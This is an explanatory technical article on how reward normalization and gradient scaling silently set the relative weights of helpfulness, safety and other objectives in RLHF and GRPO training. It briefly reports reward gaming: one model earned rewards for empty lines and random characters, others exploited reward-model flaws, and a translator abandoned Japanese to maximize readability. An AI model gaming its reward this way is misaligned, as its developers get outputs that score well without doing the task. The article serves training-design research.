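# How reward normalization and gradient scaling set the relative importance of training objectives

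## How several objectives become one training update

Reward normalization and gradient scaling are used to keep the training of a machine-learning model numerically stable. Both rescale the numbers that determine each training update, so that no score or step grows large enough to disrupt training. When a model has only one goal, or objective, this mainly affects how fast and how smoothly it learns. Most chatbots have several objectives, each with its own reward or loss. Their developers want answers that are helpful, safe, correct and not too long, but each update can change the model in only one way. Multiplying the numbers for one objective by ten, and leaving the others alone, gives that objective more influence on the change. Rescaling added for stability can therefore alter the model's priorities.

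### Rewards, losses and gradients

A reward is a score for something the model did, and higher is better. It may come from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. A loss measures error, so training minimizes it. Maximizing a reward is the same as minimizing its negative, so the same arithmetic applies to rewards and losses.

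A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has billions of them. The gradient of a reward lists, for each parameter, how fast the reward would rise if that parameter increased slightly. It can be pictured as an arrow pointing in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. The arrow's length, called the gradient norm, measures how steep that rise is. Training takes a small step along the arrow, or against it for a loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

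A language model's answer is scored only once it is complete, and the score can't be differentiated back through the words. Policy-gradient methods therefore work with the probability of each answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* splits the update into two factors, the direction in parameter space that makes a sampled answer more likely and a number for how good that answer was. The update makes the answer more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. In most current methods, this number is the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

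The formula has room for exactly one such number per answer. A developer who scores answers for helpfulness and for safety has two.

### The weighted sum

Developers usually combine rewards by scalarization, which means multiplying each reward by a weight and adding up the results (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + ...). *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice for encoding priorities, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "dominant practical workaround" for training language models on several rewards. The training algorithm then uses only the total and no longer distinguishes the individual rewards. With fixed weights, the problem is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning on a single reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes.

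The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and this carries over to policy-gradient training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give a short proof. The weighted reward that a model collects over an answer is a sum over steps of a sum over objectives. Swapping the order of the two sums turns it into a weighted sum of what the model collects for each objective separately, and the gradient splits up in the same way. With rescaling included, one training update is

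θ ← θ + α (w₁s₁g₁ + w₂s₂g₂ + … + wₙsₙgₙ)

where θ stands for the parameters, α for the learning rate, and gᵢ for the gradient of objective i in its original units. The declared weight wᵢ is the number the developer wrote down for that objective's importance. The scale factor sᵢ is the product of everything by which the various rescaling steps have multiplied it. Without rescaling, sᵢ is 1. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation, the typical distance of its scores from their mean, makes sᵢ one over that deviation, and dividing a gradient by its own length makes sᵢ one over the length.

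The product wᵢsᵢ is the effective weight, the multiplier that actually stands in front of the objective's gradient. The ratio of two effective weights is an exchange rate. If safety has an effective weight of 6 and helpfulness one of 2, training gives up as much as three points of helpfulness for one point of safety. Only such ratios express priorities. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every ranking of outcomes as it was, so that only the direction of the weight vector matters. (Several popular optimizers are indifferent to the overall scale as well.)

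*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) sets each reward's weight to one over its standard deviation, measured on about 5% of the training data, and then doubles the weight of the reward for staying on topic. The resulting 2 to 1 ratio between topic and length applies to changes of one standard deviation in each score. If topic scores varied a third as much as length scores, one point of topic would count as much as six points of length.

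The formula is exact only if every step is linear. Clipping, which cuts off values above a threshold, is not linear. A KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, also keeps the objectives from separating cleanly when developers add it to each reward. To make their derivation hold, Lu and colleagues left out the penalty and set the clipping thresholds so high that clipping almost never occurred.

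Objectives with equal effective weights can also change the parameters by different amounts, because their gradients differ in length. A large loss does not necessarily produce a large gradient. In a diagnostic run for *D2ML* (2026), a model that predicts the results of drug-screening tests, the screening stage with the most data made up 82.2% of the total loss but only 14.5% of the summed gradient norms. Someone judging influence by the loss curve would have wrongly concluded that this stage dominated training.

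### Two answers, two rankings

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt. Each answer gets a helpfulness reward of up to 10 and a safety reward of either 0 or 1. The developer gives both rewards a declared weight of 1. Across the training data, the standard deviation is 5 for helpfulness rewards and 0.5 for safety rewards.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw total | Total after dividing by 5 and 0.5 |
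|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Answer B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.8 |

The raw sum puts A ahead, 8 to 5. After the division B is ahead, 2.8 to 1.6. (Full standardization would also subtract each reward's mean, but that lowers both answers by the same amount and cannot change their order.)

Answer A scores four points higher than the other answer on helpfulness and one point lower on safety, so it ranks higher only if a safety point is worth less than four helpfulness points. In the raw sum, a safety point is worth one helpfulness point, so A ranks higher. After the division, a helpfulness point counts for 0.2 and a safety point for 2. A safety point is then worth ten helpfulness points, and A ranks lower even though the original scores haven't changed.

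The reversal carries over to the training update. If the baseline is the average of the two totals, the raw sums give a baseline of 6.5 and advantages of +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so training makes A, the unsafe answer, more likely. The rescaled sums give a baseline of 2.2 and advantages of −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B, so training makes A less likely. To divide by the standard deviations and still keep the original trade-off between helpfulness and safety, the developer would have to set weights of 5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, which looks like a ten-to-one preference for helpfulness.

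The relative influence of each reward depends on whether the rewards are normalized before or after they are added together. Group normalization, as in the widely used method GRPO, usually adds them first and then divides the total by its standard deviation, so the reward with the wider spread can dominate. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two simulated rewards whose standard deviations were 1 and 5.

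### Why the trade-off goes unstated

The 5 in the example measures the spread of the helpfulness scores. An engineer can divide by it to keep training steps a manageable size without considering how much safety should matter. But the division still fixes the trade-off between helpfulness and safety at ten to one, and this judgment is hidden because nobody stated it as a trade-off.

The raw sum was not necessarily right. It counted a point of helpfulness the same as a point of safety, but the size of each point depended on whoever chose a ten-point scale for helpfulness and a one-point scale for safety, probably without comparing the two. Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward running from −3 to 3. If a developer simply adds these, perfect formatting raises the total by one sixth as much as going from the worst tool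 call to the best. That ratio may be sensible, but it comes from the choice of ranges, and describing the two rewards as "equally weighted" does not disclose it.

Published weights do not by themselves make the trade-off between objectives clear. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) worked out the trade-offs implied by published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared the total rewards of three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. From these they calculated how many kilometres a car would have to average per collision for driving to score as well as staying parked. A low figure means that the penalty for a collision is small relative to the reward for driving.

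The calculation was possible for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave the drive that ends in a crash a higher total than the parked car. Even the strictest of the nine allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The rest probably don't reflect how bad anyone thought collisions were, since all eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

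One practical argument for lenient collision penalties is that if the penalty is too large at the start of training, a car that cannot yet drive may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem but disagree with keeping the penalty lenient. They suggest specifying the acceptable risk separately, starting training with a small penalty, and raising it until it reflects that risk.

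### When the scale matters

The exchange rate between objectives matters only when improving one means giving up some of another. In multi-objective optimization, the standard tool for identifying these cases is the Pareto front, the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Away from the front, training can still improve some objectives without worsening others, but on the front any gain on one objective requires a loss on another.

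Along the Pareto front for helpfulness and safety, the first gains in safety may reduce helpfulness very little, while later gains reduce it more and more. Training on a weighted sum, if it reaches its optimum, settles where the helpfulness lost for a little more safety matches the exchange rate set by the weights. If the weights trade one point of helpfulness for one point of safety, training settles early on the front, and if they trade ten for one, it settles much further along. Rescaling a reward changes this exchange rate and therefore moves the model from one defensible compromise to another. No test of whether the model has reached the front will detect the move, because both compromises are on it.

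Some compromises cannot be reached with any choice of weights. Suppose training can arrive at only three outcomes, with scores for helpfulness and safety of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But with any positive weights, one of the two extremes has a higher weighted total than (4, 4). Lu and colleagues explain that, in general, a weighted sum can find points where the front bulges outwards but misses those where it curves inwards.

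In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often two objectives favour different answers from the same pair, then trained language models at a range of weights. Helpfulness and correctness disagreed on about 3% of answer pairs, and both improved at every weight. Helpfulness and concision disagreed on 77%, and in the main set of runs no weight improved both. Low weights on helpfulness produced concision, and high weights produced helpfulness. The disagreement rate does not reliably predict whether two objectives can improve together. On another dataset, scored by an AI system instead of people, the rate was below 20% for all three pairs of objectives, but no model improved on both objectives, apparently in part because long, repetitive answers distorted the scoring. Each result also rests on a single training run per model.

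Conflict between objectives depends partly on the model. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, to solve maths problems correctly, concisely and clearly. In one set of runs, halving the declared weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 barely changed average accuracy over the best checkpoints (0.836 and 0.835). In two other models of about the same size, shortening answers consistently reduced accuracy.

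Weights can also matter when objectives have no lasting conflict, if training stops before satisfying all of them. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) argues that a network with enough parameters, some of them reserved for each task, can bring the training loss on every task to zero, so fitting the training data requires no trade-off. Until the losses reach zero, errors on the more heavily weighted tasks shrink first.

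Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of class weights faded as they trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs. They weighted one class against the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the share of images that a network labelled as dogs varied with the weights. After a thousand passes through the data, the weights had almost no effect on that share, because the networks had learned to classify the whole training set correctly whatever the weights. Stopping early preserved the effect, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, partly preserved it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading.

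These experiments weighted classes of examples within one objective, so they apply to separate objectives only by analogy. Even then, they give chatbot developers little reason to expect the effect of a badly chosen scale to fade during training. A helpfulness score has no point at which it is fully satisfied, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Training usually ends when the budget runs out or the results look good enough, before any objective is fully optimized.

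## Where a reward's scale comes from and how RLHF resets it

In the example of the two answers, somebody chose a ten-point scale for helpfulness and a one-point scale for safety. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the reward model's scale comes instead from a statistical fit to their choices.

Developers collect comparisons because people are bad at giving absolute scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, found that labelers struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. But training needs a number for each answer, so developers have to estimate one from the comparisons.

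### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a positive strength, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is A's share of the two strengths, s_A / (s_A + s_B). The reward r is the logarithm of the strength, so s = eʳ. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

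where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Read backwards, the formula makes the gap between two rewards equal to the log odds of the preference, ln(P / (1 − P)). A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer A, and gaps of 2.2 and 4.6 correspond to 90% and 99%. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps predict the recorded choices as well as possible.

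The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt and subtracting 7 from every answer to another changes no prediction. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) states the general result that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) fit the comparisons equally well for any function C of the prompt x. A reward of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is therefore not evidence that the model handled the first prompt better.

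In a weighted sum this constant is harmless, because every answer to the prompt receives it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes earlier work that shifts rewards to average zero on each prompt, which reduces variance without changing any ranking. The constant does matter to a rule that compares the levels of different rewards, such as max-min training, which tries to raise whichever reward is lowest. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, point out that a reward lying below all the others for every answer would then largely decide the outcome alone. To prevent this, they subtract a separate quantity for each prompt, which aligns the levels but doesn't change the gaps between answers, and so doesn't change the scale.

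The constant can also affect a standard deviation. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, and the average rewards of different prompts have a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation over a batch of many prompts is then √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. Dividing rewards by it cuts their effective weight by more than half, and part of that cut comes from differences between prompts that the comparisons never determined.

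### What sets the size of the gaps

The comparisons determine the size of the reward gaps, which reflects how consistently annotators prefer one answer to the other. Suppose 95% of annotators agree on which of two medical answers is more polite, and 70% agree on which is more accurate. The fitted gaps are 2.9 for politeness and 0.85 for accuracy. In an unweighted sum, the more polite answer beats the more accurate one by a wide margin because accuracy was harder to judge, even though nobody said that politeness matters more.

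Agreement also varies between groups of annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group of labelers 77.3%. If all pairs were equally hard, these rates would imply reward gaps of about 1.6 and 1.9, and having the second group label the training data would have stretched the reward scale by about a sixth.

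Within a single objective, a wide reward gap usually means a large difference in quality, because people agree more often when one answer is much better than the other. This inference fails between objectives, since annotators may be unanimous about a trivial formatting error and split over a dangerous dosage.

The scale also depends on how developers train the reward model. If a model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its rewards lowers the loss further, so the scale can keep growing throughout training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained reward models for five passes through the data, until the average loss was below 0.04 on general chat and below 0.005 on mathematics. Those losses imply average reward gaps of at least 3.2 and 5.3 between the preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs. To compare models, the researchers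 divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, because they considered differences in scale between models arbitrary.

Developers can also widen the gaps between rewards on purpose. For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, annotators recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The training loss described in *Llama 2* (2023) adds a margin that pushes the two answers' rewards further apart, with a larger margin for stronger preferences. This puts some information about magnitude back into the reward, on a scale that depends on the margins Meta chose.

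### Resetting the scale against a reference set

Ziegler and colleagues sampled answers from the language model as it was before RLHF, then shifted and rescaled the reward model so that its rewards for these answers had mean 0 and variance 1. They said they did this to keep the reward's scale consistent across training. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the language model was learning, each time from a new random final layer, so without this step each version could have had a different scale.

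Two later OpenAI projects only shifted the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set the average reward of the human-written reference summaries to 0. InstructGPT did the same with answers written by labelers, because shifting the reward doesn't change the reward model's loss. Neither paper describes dividing by the standard deviation at this step, so the reward kept the scale it had after the reward model was fitted.

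Researchers still use full standardization, and they usually describe it as a way to stabilize training. Lambert lists it among the implementation details of RLHF and says it stabilizes training more than squeezing rewards into the range from 0 to 1. *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) adopted it after the model had learned to collect high rewards for empty lines and random characters. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) says its own version is "applied only to stabilize PPO-style optimization" (PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model). However, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) found that PPO training followed similar trajectories with and without reward scaling.

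### Halving the reward or doubling the KL penalty

Even with a single reward model, RLHF usually has two objectives, the reward and a KL penalty. For each answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability at the start of training. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The size of the reward relative to the penalty therefore determined how much style mattered relative to coherence.

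Halving the reward has the same effect on this ratio as doubling β:

½r − β·KL = ½ (r − 2β·KL)

The remaining factor of ½ affects only the size of the steps. The model that maximizes reward minus penalty has a known form, π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Reward and β enter it only as a ratio. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often:

| Reward gap | β | Odds after training | Share of the better answer |
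|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

A published β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. With several rewards, the exponent becomes (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)/β. Adding another reward often widens the differences in total reward between responses, which weakens the relative effect of the KL penalty even though β is unchanged.

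The KL penalty's weight relative to the reward depends on whether developers subtract it before or after standardizing. Suppose a reward has a standard deviation of 4 and β is 0.1. If developers standardize the reward and then subtract the penalty, each unit of KL cancels out 0.4 points of the original reward. *REINFORCE++* (2025) subtracts the penalty first and standardizes the result over the whole batch. This divides both terms by the same number, so each unit of KL still cancels out 0.1 points.

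Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they set a target distance and adjusted β automatically during training. Doubling the reward scale would then mostly double β. Adjusting β doesn't change the balance between two rewards within the sum.

### Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness

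For *Llama 2*, Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness because a single model has difficulty doing well on both. Each model used a sigmoid to give answers a score between 0 and 1. The safety score became the reward if it was below 0.15 or if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers. Otherwise, the helpfulness score became the reward. Meta then undid the sigmoid, standardized the result (the paper calls this whitening) and subtracted the KL penalty. Meta's stated reasons for whitening were stability and a proper balance with that penalty. The penalty's coefficient, β, was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, so one standard deviation of reward offset 100 or 200 units of KL, respectively.

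A ranking loss alone does not determine the absolute level of a score, so a threshold like 0.15 has to be checked against labeled answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers this threshold flagged were unsafe, and it flagged 55% of all unsafe answers. When a prompt was untagged, an unsafe answer that the threshold did not flag was rewarded only for helpfulness.

Even with the switch, training still depends on an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, because it compares answers scored by different reward models. Within one answer, helpfulness can't make up for a safety score below 0.15. But suppose one answer to an untagged prompt is flagged with a safety score of 0.14, and another is harmless but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The switch uses these scores as the rewards, and the later steps preserve their order, so training favors the flagged answer. How often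 this happens depends on how the scales of the two reward models line up. Whitening after the switch can't correct it, since it applies one mean and one standard deviation to both kinds of score.

### Summing probabilities of being good enough

Wang and colleagues started from the question of what the sum of two rewards ought to mean. They call an answer good on some property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of that is p = σ(r − r_ref), and any constant attached to the prompt cancels. They then asked for a trained model that produces each answer in proportion to its original probability times its probability of being good. Comparing this goal with the formula for π* above shows which reward achieves it (with β at 1):

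u = log σ(r − r_ref)

The sum of two transformed rewards is log p₁ + log p₂ = log(p₁p₂). If the two judgments are independent given the prompt and answer, this is the log probability that the answer is good on both properties, so adding the rewards acts as a logical AND.

In one example, an answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same sum for both answers, so training doesn't favor the balanced one. The transformed rewards favor it by a factor of 0.81/0.45, or about 1.8. The transform also reduces the gain from improving an answer that already scores high. Moving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes an answer ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

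The relative weight of each property now depends on the answer. The slope of u is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer beats the reference on that property. A point of raw reward therefore counts for 0.5 where the answer is level with the reference and for 0.01 where it is almost certain to win. An answer that is 99% likely to win on helpfulness but only 50% likely to win on safety gains fifty times as much from a point of safety as from a point of helpfulness. This holds only to the extent that the reward gaps between answer and reference are accurate log odds. If an overtrained reward model inflates the gaps, p will be too high and properties will lose weight too early.

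Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The baseline was the best of several weighted sums of the raw rewards, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. The researchers attribute the advantage close to the starting model mainly to the AND effect. Further out, the raw sum deteriorated as the model exploited flaws in the reward models, and the advantage became much larger. In separate experiments on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

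The test suited the method, because a win required the balance that the transform is built to produce, and the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Researchers using the transform still have to set priorities. They added the rewards without weights, but they note that the reference levels serve the same purpose as weights. A lower reference for helpfulness is easier to beat, which leaves more of the training pressure for harmlessness. In the RLHF runs, they set the helpfulness reference at the starting model's 75th percentile, after seeing that the weighted sum worked best with 60% of the weight on helpfulness.

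### Frozen and moving statistics

A developer who standardizes rewards has to decide when to measure their mean and standard deviation. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), open-source PPO code usually measures them once, on a calibration dataset. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes an alternative, which is to recompute them from each batch the model generates.

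The exchange rate between rewards can drift when the statistics used to standardize them are updated during training. In the earlier example, helpfulness had a standard deviation of 5. Safety was scored 0 or 1 and had a standard deviation of 0.5, as it would if the model were safe half the time. Standardizing therefore made a safety point worth ten helpfulness points. If training raises the share of safe answers to 99% and leaves the spread of helpfulness unchanged, the standard deviation of safety falls to about 0.1, and a safety point becomes worth fifty helpfulness points. Some developers might welcome the extra pressure on the last unsafe answers, but it increases without anyone deciding that it should or changing the declared weights.

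In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) normalize rewards with fixed statistics. Their medical chatbot, built at Alibaba, learns from a mixture of yes-or-no rules and continuous reward-model scores. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample many answers from the starting model and record each reward's mean and standard deviation. They use those numbers to standardize rewards for the rest of training, and clip the standardized values at a limit such as 5. They argue that moving statistics would keep shifting the optimization target, because the model changes fast early in training.

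Freezing keeps the exchange rate constant at a value that depends on the starting model. If that model had already been safe 99% of the time, the rate in the example would have been frozen at fifty to one.

The main experiments of Xu and colleagues compare two ways of setting weights on top of the frozen statistics, so they are weak evidence about freezing itself. One scheme continually adjusted the weights so that every reward contributed an equal share of the total. This caused oscillation. Formatting improved quickly and lost weight, then got worse, and its weight rose again. Standardized rewards average about zero at the start, so each share was a ratio of numbers near zero, which probably contributed to the problem. The other scheme raised the weight of rewards that were far below target or looked risky and lowered it for rewards that duplicated each other. On 100 difficult cases, physicians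 who did not know which model had written each answer found 9 severe errors with this scheme and 21 with equal shares. The second scheme also changed the relative weights during training, but it followed rules that the developers had written down.

### Using only the ranking

Some methods use only the order of rewards, not their size. Up to its fourth round of RLHF, Meta trained Llama 2 only by rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. Doubling every reward, or changing the rewards in any other way that preserves their order, leaves the selected answer the same.

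This protection covers only the final total. When developers add two rewards and pick the answer with the highest sum, the scale of each reward still affects which answer wins. Wang and colleagues drew up to 191 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined reward. Summing the transformed rewards again worked better than summing the raw ones, even though the selection used only the ranking.

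Developers could remove the separate scales by ranking the answers on each objective and adding up the ranks. Suppose answer P scores 8.1 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, and answer Q scores 8.0 and 0.95. Each ranks first on one objective, so they tie, although Q is far safer and barely less helpful. Suppose the model also wrote a third answer that scores 8.05 and 0.05, worse than P on both objectives. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, P now gets 5 points and Q gets 4, so the third answer has turned a tie into a win for the unsafe answer. Adding ranks treats one place in helpfulness as equal to one place in safety, but how much actual helpfulness or safety a place represents depends on which other answers the model wrote.

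### Can reliability stand in for importance?

*ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives each rule's weight from the ratings themselves. The researchers had a language model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as the prevention of discrimination. For each rule they computed the entropy of its ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the possible scores and low when they cluster on a few. Ratings on higher-entropy rules were less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 between entropy and accuracy across the ten rules. ENCORE therefore makes each weight proportional to e^(−H/2), where H is the rule's entropy, so one extra unit of entropy cuts a rule's weight by about 40%.

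On the safety portion of RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of answers, ENCORE scored 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, the overall score rose more, from 77.7% to 83.1%, mostly because of gains on harmless requests that a model should answer.

Entropy is an indirect measure of reliability. A rule that uses all five points of a scale equally often has the highest possible entropy, but it could still score the better answer higher every time. A rule that gives every answer full marks has zero entropy, so it receives the largest weight even though it does not distinguish between answers. Li and colleagues support this use of entropy with a theorem about rules that do not rate the preferred answers higher. Those rules deserve little weight because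 they are uninformative, whatever their entropy. The link between entropy and accuracy therefore rests on observations of ten rules, which the researchers picked from 100 with GPT-4's help.

An objective's weight should reflect how much a real improvement in it is worth, which even a perfect measure of reliability would not capture. ENCORE's benchmark tests how well rewards predict which answer people preferred overall, and a noisy rule predicts that poorly. But privacy violations may be hard to rate and still do more damage than rudeness, which is easy to rate. If privacy loses weight because its ratings are noisy, training puts less pressure on the model to protect it.

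Reliability belongs in the calculation as a separate factor. In the simplest model of measurement error, if half the variance in a score is noise, the best estimate of the true difference between two answers is half the measured one. If a developer considers privacy three times as important as tone, and the standardized scores have reliabilities of 0.5 for privacy and 0.9 for tone, the weights would be 1.5 and 0.9. Raw Bradley–Terry rewards already include a similar reduction, because inconsistent annotators produce small gaps between the rewards of different answers. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation removes this reduction and gives the noisiest reward the same spread as the most reliable one.

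## Normalizing several rewards together or separately

Ziegler and colleagues standardized rewards over samples from the starting model, and *REINFORCE++* standardizes them over the whole training batch. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses a much smaller set, the handful of answers the model has just generated for one prompt.

### The group advantage

The DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO in 2024 as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and this prediction serves as the baseline. GRPO drops the network. The model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward becomes the baseline. The advantage of answer j is

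A_j = (r_j − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

An answer that scores one standard deviation above its group's average gets an advantage of +1, whatever units the reward came in.

The formula takes one reward per answer. A developer with several rewards can add them first and standardize the total (sum-then-normalize):

A_j = (T_j − mean(T)) / std(T), where T_j = w₁r₁ⱼ + w₂r₂ⱼ + …

Or the developer can standardize each reward first and add the results (normalize-then-sum):

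A_j = w₁ (r₁ⱼ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + w₂ (r₂ⱼ − mean(r₂)) / std(r₂) + …

Developers can sum several rewards and then normalize the total, or normalize each reward and then sum the results. Both methods use means and standard deviations from one group. Liu and colleagues describe the first as the usual practice, while MO-GRPO and GDPO use the second. GDPO also standardizes the final sum over the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow as developers add rewards. This last step doesn't change the rewards' relative weights, because it divides every sum by the same number.

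Here is a group of four answers, with a declared weight of 1 on each reward:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Advantage, sum-then-normalize | Advantage, normalize-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | +1.17 | −0.39 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | +0.65 | +1.02 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −1.43 | −0.76 |

Sum-then-normalize reinforces the unsafe answer more than any other, while normalize-then-sum makes it less likely. Sum-then-normalize divides both rewards by the standard deviation of the total, so a safety point is worth one helpfulness point, as declared. Normalize-then-sum divides helpfulness by 2.24 and safety by 0.43, so a safety point is worth about 5.2 helpfulness points.

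### Why the wider reward dominates the sum

Ichihara and colleagues prove that under sum-then-normalize, a reward's correlation with the advantage depends on how widely that reward varies. The proof is short. The advantage is the total reward T, shifted by a constant and divided by a positive number, and neither operation changes a correlation. So reward Rᵢ is exactly as correlated with the advantage as with T:

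Corr(Rᵢ, A) = Cov(Rᵢ, T) / (σᵢσ_T) = (σᵢ² + sum of Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over the other rewards) / (σᵢσ_T)

If the rewards are uncorrelated, their covariances are zero and the expression reduces to σᵢ/σ_T. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 25), or about 5.10. Their correlations with the total are then 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the same algebra holds in a group of any size if the measured variances and covariances replace the true ones.

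The result is worse when the rewards conflict. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, their covariance is −2.5, and the narrow reward's correlation with the advantage is (1 − 2.5)/4.58, or about −0.33. Answers that do better on the narrow reward then tend to get lower advantages, so training pushes that reward down. With these standard deviations, this happens whenever the correlation between the two rewards is below −0.2.

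Standardizing the rewards before adding them together gives each a standard deviation of 1. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards. If two rewards have correlation ρ with each other, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, so neither can dominate. This correlation approaches zero as ρ approaches −1, because the two rewards cancel each other.

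With three rewards, the balance can fail because separate normalization corrects for differences in scale but not for counting one quality twice. If two of the rewards largely measure the same thing, with a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent, the formula gives 0.87 for each of the overlapping pair and 0.46 for the third.

### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested the two orders on translation from English into easily readable Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned score of how well a translation matches a reference, and jReadability, which rates how easy a Japanese text is to read. For one of their models, jReadability varied more than BLEURT throughout GRPO training, which is the problem case in the theorem.

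These results are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's.

| | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually avoided Japanese altogether. When asked to translate a sentence about technology and working from home, it replied with a simplified sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The MO-GRPO model replied in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

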